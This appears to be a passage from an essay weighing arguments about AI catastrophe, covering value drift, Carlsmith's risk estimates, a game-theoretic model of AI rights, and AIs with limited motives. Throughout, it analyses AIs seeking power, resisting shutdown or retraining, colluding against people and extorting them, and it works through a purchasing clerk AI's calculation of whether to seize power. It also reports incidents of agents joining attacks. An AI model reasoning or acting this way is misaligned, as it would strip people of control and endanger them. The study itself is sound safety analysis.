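Hanson expects both human and AI values to drift, together at first and later with less human influence on the AIs. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he predicts that technology and the economy will change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so, and that culture will keep pace. If he is right, some of us may live to see human descendants who are stronger than we are and have very different values. He says that even without AI, the older generation's hopes of retiring and living on its investments are far from assured.

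Hanson adds in *AI is Acceleration* that stopping such change would require unprecedented power over our descendants. He also predicts that AIs will bring wages down to what an AI needs to keep running, because their numbers can grow so quickly. Love, friendship and parenting are still relatively free from the discipline of work, but competition among AIs could end that freedom sooner. This is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that AIs will inherit our values from our jobs, because on his account much of what we value most has survived by staying outside those jobs.

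AI values could also drift much faster than human ones. If each generation has a 95% chance of keeping a particular value from the last, the chance that the value survives 14 generations is about 49%. Fourteen human generations of 30 years each take 420 years, but 14 generations of AIs would take only seven if developers replaced them every six months. These numbers are invented, but Millidge notes that training a new model now commonly takes three to six months.

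Hanson isn't sure why he should care how many years a change in values takes, rather than how much the creatures involved experience during it. One reason is that somebody needs time to notice the change and respond. Many generations can argue about whether to keep a value that disappears over 420 years, but if it disappears in seven, the hospital may not discover the change until a patient complains. Hanson relies on a long period in which people react to what AIs do, so he should care about speed too.

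In his August essay for Quillette, Hanson again appeals to natural selection, which favours supporting one's descendants. He compares people who fear AI to people who would forbid anyone to leave Earth because settlers in space might eventually outnumber and threaten those who stayed. But what natural selection favours doesn't tell us what we ought to want, and people who use contraception don't treat it as a guide. A commenter on *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* thought the possibility that all humans die deserved more attention as a difference between the two cases.

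*Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* questions whether AIs are our descendants. It predicts that AI companies will give AIs a somewhat arbitrary mix of the values that are easiest to build in and the values of the most influential developers. On its view, AIs with the easiest values would not count as descendants, while AIs that copied influential people's culture would prompt a more familiar mixture of approval and worry. Hanson is open to this objection because he calls AIs our descendants on the grounds that they will carry on features such as friendship, law and laughter. If they don't, they aren't our descendants by his own definition, so he can't use descent as a separate reason for reassurance.

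Carlsmith is willing to suppose that Hanson is right about humans, and that even without AI, human values might drift until our descendants created a world that was worthless from our point of view. Hanson uses this possibility to argue that we shouldn't single out AIs. Carlsmith replies that anyone who wants the future to have value would then have reason to take more care over human values as well.

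Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone is glad to have the values they ended up with. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be grateful to us for not interfering. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, after careful thought, that they left us free. Perhaps they would, if reasoning led from their values to ours. But Hanson says that reasoning played little part and that most of the change came from competition and changing circumstances. This makes the Greeks an odd example to follow, since on his account they would still be horrified by us on reflection.

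Taking more care need not mean freezing today's values or brainwashing anyone. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. You have done nothing to Sally, because she never existed. But Carlsmith admits that the example fits AI badly, because developers repeatedly alter a mind that already exists, which raises much more serious worries about brainwashing.

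Carlsmith's reply defeats Hanson's argument that drift in human values is a reason for calm. It doesn't show how much control would be worth its dangers, and Carlsmith shares Hanson's discomfort about imposing values on our successors. Much depends on how far values would drift. Few people would want a world government to keep their great-grandchildren interested in music, but many would accept strict limits on AIs if the likely alternative were AIs that no longer cared whether humanity continued.

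## What arguments about catastrophe take from this step

Most fears of an AI catastrophe rest on an argument with four premises:

1. People build very capable AI agents that can plan and act over long periods.
2. Some of these agents have aims that conflict with ours.
3. Those aims give them reason to seek power.
4. People fail to stop them.

If all four are true, people permanently lose control of the future and may also die. Conflicting aims lead to power-seeking because money, equipment and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. An AI purchasing clerk that cares only about filling orders can't fill them after the hospital switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

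If Hanson is right that AIs trained to fit the economy will share our values, the conflict of aims disappears and the argument fails, provided the shared values include the ones that keep a powerful AI from killing or disempowering people. Some dangers would remain even then. Criminals could misuse obedient AIs. Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that if two hostile groups of people each gave an AI their own aims, the AIs would be in conflict too. Carlsmith observes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that even an AI with perfect long-term values, like the "Sovereign" described earlier, would have reason to take over.

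### Putting numbers on the argument

Carlsmith estimated the risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he made public in April 2021. It splits the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability if the rows above are true |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build capable AI agents that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
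| It is much harder to build agents that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some agents in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% |

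Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Hanson's inference bears most directly on the 40% given to the premise that alignment is difficult, meaning that a safe AI is harder to build than one that merely looks good to a buyer. If making an AI attractive to employers also gave it our values, the two jobs would be nearly the same. If this cut the 40% to 4%, the total would fall from about 5% to about 0.5%. The same tenfold cut would reduce the later estimate to more than 1%.

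This assumes the other five figures stay the same, which is unlikely because several of them depend on what AIs value. AIs that shared our values could help people catch the few that didn't, so power-seeking would do less damage and escape human control less often. If AIs did take over, the future they shaped might also be less of a loss. Lowering the last three figures to 40%, 20% and 70% brings the total down to about 0.1%.

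But they could also rise. The remaining 4% covers cases in which alignment proved hard after all, perhaps after years in which AIs had behaved so well that people handed over more to them and checked them less. If the last three figures were 90%, 70% and 95% in those cases, the total would be about 1.2%. All these adjustments are invented, but they show that the same change to the alignment premise can produce totals that differ by a factor of ten.

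No one should be certain of the inference either. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is sound, which would make the alignment figure 4%, and a 10% chance that it is wrong, in which case the figure stays at 40%. The average is 7.6%, and the total risk is about 1%. More than half of that risk comes from the 10% chance that the inference is wrong, so even someone who mostly believes Hanson should want to know whether people would be safe without shared values.

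### Incentives and the legal order

Hanson's argument that people would be safe relies mostly on incentives. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical post, quotes his comparison of AIs to large organisations. He admits that organisations are hard to control, but says competition between them "keeps them tolerable". In his view, some AI ventures would suffer something like a coup, but if each was only a small part of the world, humans as a whole "would do fine".

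The post replies that these AIs will be much more intelligent than any organisation, so our modest success at controlling organisations is very weak evidence about whether we could control them. It adds that Hanson describes a world in which superhuman AI has arrived and hasn't killed us, which is the point in dispute. A commenter objected that an AI becomes dominant only after it has outgrown all the others, so its later intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth.

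Another commenter answered that developers had no good way to measure dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically halt a training run when a model acquired them. The reply was that businesses track revenue closely and would soon investigate if customers began to leave. But a hostile AI has no reason to annoy customers before it is ready to act, just as the ambitious clerk described earlier has no reason to forge a quote that might get it dismissed. Developers have improved since that exchange in 2023. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, without a fall in revenue to prompt it. It is still uncertain how well such tests would work on an AI that was trying to pass them.

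Barnett would go further and bring AIs into the legal system, with a carefully chosen set of rights. A paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability might have to deceive people if it couldn't own anything, but if it could buy paperclips, it would have a reason not to steal them, because a conviction would interrupt its work. He accepts that this wouldn't restrain an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but he thinks such aims are rare.

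Byrnes replied that crime can be profitable even for an AI with the right to own property. He imagines an AI that could double its wealth if its interfering human business partners fell ill and died. It can secretly release a disease, with a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if getting caught costs it everything, the AI ends up on average with 1.2 times its original wealth. The AI can't fall ill, and if it has no feeling for human norms, none of its own motives would stop it.

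Barnett answers that in the near future people will control enough of the physical world to make such a crime very risky. Later, he thinks, people will matter too little to be worth attacking, much as hunter-gatherers rarely stand in anyone's way today. That comparison is not very reassuring, because many hunter-gatherers lost their land to people who had no quarrel with them but wanted the land. His argument about ageing is better. People protect the old partly because they expect to be old themselves, and today's AIs may expect to be weak compared with later ones. They would then have a selfish reason to support norms that protect the less capable, though those norms might cover outdated AIs and exclude humans.

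### A model of war and trade

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, use game theory to work out which rights would help. The AIs they model have goals that conflict with ours and can anticipate what people will do. These AIs are moderately powerful, so they might defeat human control but would run some risk in trying.

Under present law an AI is property, so its owner can switch it off or retrain it when it pursues the wrong goals. Either would stop it from achieving them. The AI expects this and has reason to attack first, which gives people more reason to shut it down. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't deter it, because it already expects to be switched off or retrained.

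| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

An attack here is any attempt to disempower the other side permanently, including shutting down or retraining an AI. As in the prisoner's dilemma between the clerk and the supplier's AI, each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

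Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order depends on several assumptions. A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used. Attacks destroy some of what there is to gain, and attacks by both sides destroy more. Attacking is also better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

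In the model, a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed can make AIs prefer obedience to war. If people exploit AIs and the AIs obey, the right gives AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500, while war would give AIs 1,000. But people give something up whenever they keep this promise, so AIs have little reason to believe it, especially if people expect AIs to grow stronger and would rather strike while they can win. Whether the right works also depends on the payoffs. If a successful surprise attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, that isn't enough to give AIs the 1,000 they could get by fighting and still leave humans the 3,000 they could get from peace.

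Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because no court would survive to enforce it against the winner, but they could make ordinary deals. For example, people might provide computing power in return for a vaccine designed by an AI. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. A side that attacks can collect 5,000 once, while a side that keeps trading passes 5,000 after 1,667 deals and goes on gaining.

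On his podcast, in the episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked whether reputation could support this trade without legal rights, since few people sue over a bad purchase. Salib agreed that reputation does a lot to support trade, but thinks it partly relies on law. At present a developer could take everything in its AI's account, because the money would legally belong to the developer. An AI in that position has little to gain from a reputation for fair dealing.

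Contract rights don't remove the danger of war from the model. If one side attacks while the other goes on trading, the trader gets nothing, so each side should still attack if it is sure that the other will. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and argue that the large gains from trade make peace the more stable result. Their payoffs can show how large the gains have to be. Let $V$ be the total value of continued trade to one side, and $p$ the chance it gives to the other side staying peaceful. Trading is better than attacking if

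$$p>\frac{1000}{V-4000}.$$

After 1,667 deals $V$ is 5,001, so each side has to be more than 99.9% sure of the other. If they expect 2,000 deals, each has to be more than 50% sure, and if they expect 10,000, only about 4%. The more deals the two sides expect, the less they need to trust each other for trade to survive.

If trade may end, promising more deals can't always make up for discounting later gains. Salib and Goldstein leave out any such discount, and say that including one would in general just mean that more deals were needed. But if each deal has a chance $e$ of being the last, the expected total is $3/e$, which exceeds 5,000 only when $e$ is below 0.06%. With one deal a day, AIs would need to expect trade to last more than about four and a half years on average. The scale is arbitrary, but any AI that doubts how long people will have something to sell faces the same problem.

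People might have something to sell even after AIs could do every job better. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300. In the same way, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines, because people don't need those chips to live. But if it was short of energy, people would be using energy it needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that their model then breaks down, and that the AI would do best to take all the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". An energy shortage is hard to rule out, since AI chips need large amounts of electricity.

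They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings fit the model, but in each case both sides were human and neither expected the other to become useless.

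### When AIs hold most of the hard power

Salib told Filan that the model doesn't apply to AIs too weak to resist us, or to AIs so strong that they risk almost nothing by attacking. Carlsmith doubts that law would keep protecting people if AIs had most of the hard power, which is close to the second case. Contract rights don't resolve this worry, because courts rely on others to enforce their orders. If AIs staff the police and the army, people can enforce a contract with an AI only with the help of other AIs.

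Whether they would get that help depends partly on whether AIs act as one bloc. The reader of Carlsmith's essay who compared AIs to smart people, a group that has never united against everyone else, added two arguments against assuming that AIs would. One is that stories of AI takeover often treat many copies of a model as one agent. Cotra, for example, uses the name Alex both for a single copy and for all of them together. The other is that an AI trained to catch deception in other AIs has no obvious reason to join them when it finds some, since it needn't think of itself as "an AI" opposed to "the humans".

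Nearly all the agents already in contact joined the attack on Hugging Face, which gives some reason to doubt this. But those agents had similar tasks, and nobody had trained them to police one another. A more informative test would put agents with different developers and duties in the same position and make some of them responsible for reporting the rest.

AIs might also cooperate against people without any sense of solidarity, because each would gain from a share of what people own. Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that since war is costly, rational opponents can usually find a settlement that both prefer to it. Byrnes replies that the settlement may amount to extortion. People would give up some of their property to avoid a war, and would later have to give up more because they had less to bargain with. In the end the AIs might offer them only a painless death.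 Barnett doubts this would happen, because he expects AIs to create so much wealth that people could retire comfortably even on poor terms.

Hanson's argument that robbing one group makes everyone else's property less safe would apply to AIs too, but there is some historical reason to doubt it. Salib and Goldstein, explaining why AIs would need protection from harm as well as contracts, mention that Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his loans from them came due. English property law survived, and Christian landowners kept their estates. A legal system can stay reliable for those with power while it fails a group that is easy to identify, as humans would be, and can't fight back.

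### Safe AIs with limited motives

AIs might also be safe because they don't want much. Carlsmith argues for this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that he wrote in late 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He finds it plausible that AIs will have strange drives, and he accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless future. But he thinks developers can aim for something easier, an AI that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options such as resisting shutdown.

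Four features of an AI's motives matter here. They are how content it is with the best permitted option, how much it dislikes the means of going rogue, how much it fears failure, and how much it wants the power it could gain, which Carlsmith calls ambition. A rough sum shows how they interact. Suppose the purchasing clerk values its ordinary work at 10. Seizing power would require lies that it dislikes by 20, would gain it 100 if it succeeded, and would cost it 50 if it failed. With a chance of success $p$, the attempt is worth

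$$100p-50(1-p)-20.$$

If $p$ is 10%, the attempt is worth −55 and the clerk keeps ordering gloves. If $p$ is 99%, it is worth 78.5 and the clerk tries it. But if the clerk wants little beyond its job, so that success would gain it only 15, the attempt is worth about −6 even at 99%, and the clerk keeps working. This is true even if the clerk doesn't love patients or anything else that people love.

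Companies want AIs that pursue distant results, such as profits over ten years. Carlsmith points out that wanting such results is far from wanting to control all future galaxies. He adds that plenty of useful work, including watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, needs no long-term goals. When a task requires them, he would want the AI to pursue them only because it was instructed to.

He also wants the AI to judge actions as well as outcomes. An AI that tried to minimise the number of lies might tell one now to prevent five later, while an AI that simply refuses to lie wouldn't, even if it foresaw that refusing would lead it to tell five later. Similarly, an AI that refuses rogue actions would let people switch it off, even though it couldn't follow instructions once it was off.

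Carlsmith thinks such refusals can survive small errors in an AI's concepts. Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some odd cases. It may still refuse all the lies that matter, much as two honest people can disagree about surprise parties and both be trustworthy with money. Extending his comparison with image classifiers, he says that a program with a slightly wrong concept of a cat can still sort photographs well, but the error may dominate the result if the program has to produce the most cat-like image possible. He likens turning down rogue options to sorting photographs, and shaping the whole future according to one's values to producing that image.

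Greater capability weakens these protections. In the clerk's sum, fear of failure matters a lot when the chance of success is 10% and hardly at all when it is 99%. A more capable AI may also find ways to take control that its scruples don't cover. If the clerk with little ambition finds one that it dislikes by only 2 instead of 20, the attempt is worth about 12, more than its ordinary work. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. Making the scruples absolute isn't a good solution, because an AI that could never risk a lie might spend all its effort checking whether it was about to tell one.

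Strange motives make an AI's behavior harder to predict, and developers still can't safely test what an AI would do if it had a real chance of taking over. Carlsmith therefore places most of his hope in AIs of intermediate capability, whose options people can still restrict. He wants to use them for safety research and move quickly to better methods, because he doesn't want anyone to build a superintelligence whose motives nobody understands.

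Hundreds of agents joined the break-in during the July attack, though the investigators described none with plans beyond the test. This suggests that an AI with short-term aims can do serious harm if it has too little aversion to the means, even though it may have no use for lasting power.

Limited motives are also hard to combine with the plan for trade. An AI will give up a chance to attack for the sake of future deals only if it cares about the future, and Carlsmith would like many AIs to care about it very little. He also wants people to be able to shut down and retrain AIs, which Salib and Goldstein count as an attack. Contract rights make more sense for AIs that already have long-term goals of their own, while limited motives make more sense for AIs whose goals developers can still shape. A developer that couldn't tell which kind of AI it had might give property and legal protection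 to one it should have retrained.

### If the inference is only partly true

AIs might take on some human values from their training and miss others. If this halved Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment and changed nothing else, his original estimate of the probability of catastrophe would fall from about 5% to about 2.6%. But the effect would depend heavily on which AIs acquired which values.

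Training AIs to fit the human economy would most plausibly teach them the rules of working life, such as keeping contracts and not stealing. An AI that cared about these rules would dislike more of the ways to seize power, even if it had no wider concern for people. This would help most with an AI that had little ambition, and it would also make AIs more reliable trading partners. It would help less with an AI that could invent ways to seize power that the rules don't mention.

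Making AIs more like humans isn't always safer, since they might also take on people's ambition, resentment and wish to be free. It would be safer if AIs took on our scruples but not our hunger for status, and employers have some reason to prefer that combination.

Suppose that 99% of AIs trained to fit the human economy come to share human values. If the exceptions are scattered, the other AIs may be able to catch them. But if nearly all AIs are copies of a few models, "99%" may mean a 99% chance that all of them share human values and a 1% chance that none does, in which case no AI would be left to catch the others. Using models from several developers would help, unless they all learned the same faults from the same text and similar training.

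Even a weak liking for people could matter once machines could do every job more cheaply. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might prefer to have humans do certain jobs, as some people prefer handmade furniture. People would then still have something to sell, and the trade that gives AIs a reason for peace could last much longer.

Finally, the inference might hold for early AIs and fail for later ones, which is close to what Hanson expects. This would help Carlsmith's plan, since he wants to use early AIs for safety research. An early AI that shared our scruples would be less likely to sabotage that research or hide its results. But developers would also need it to notice when its successors were becoming dangerous and say so without being asked, and few jobs in today's economy train an AI to do that.
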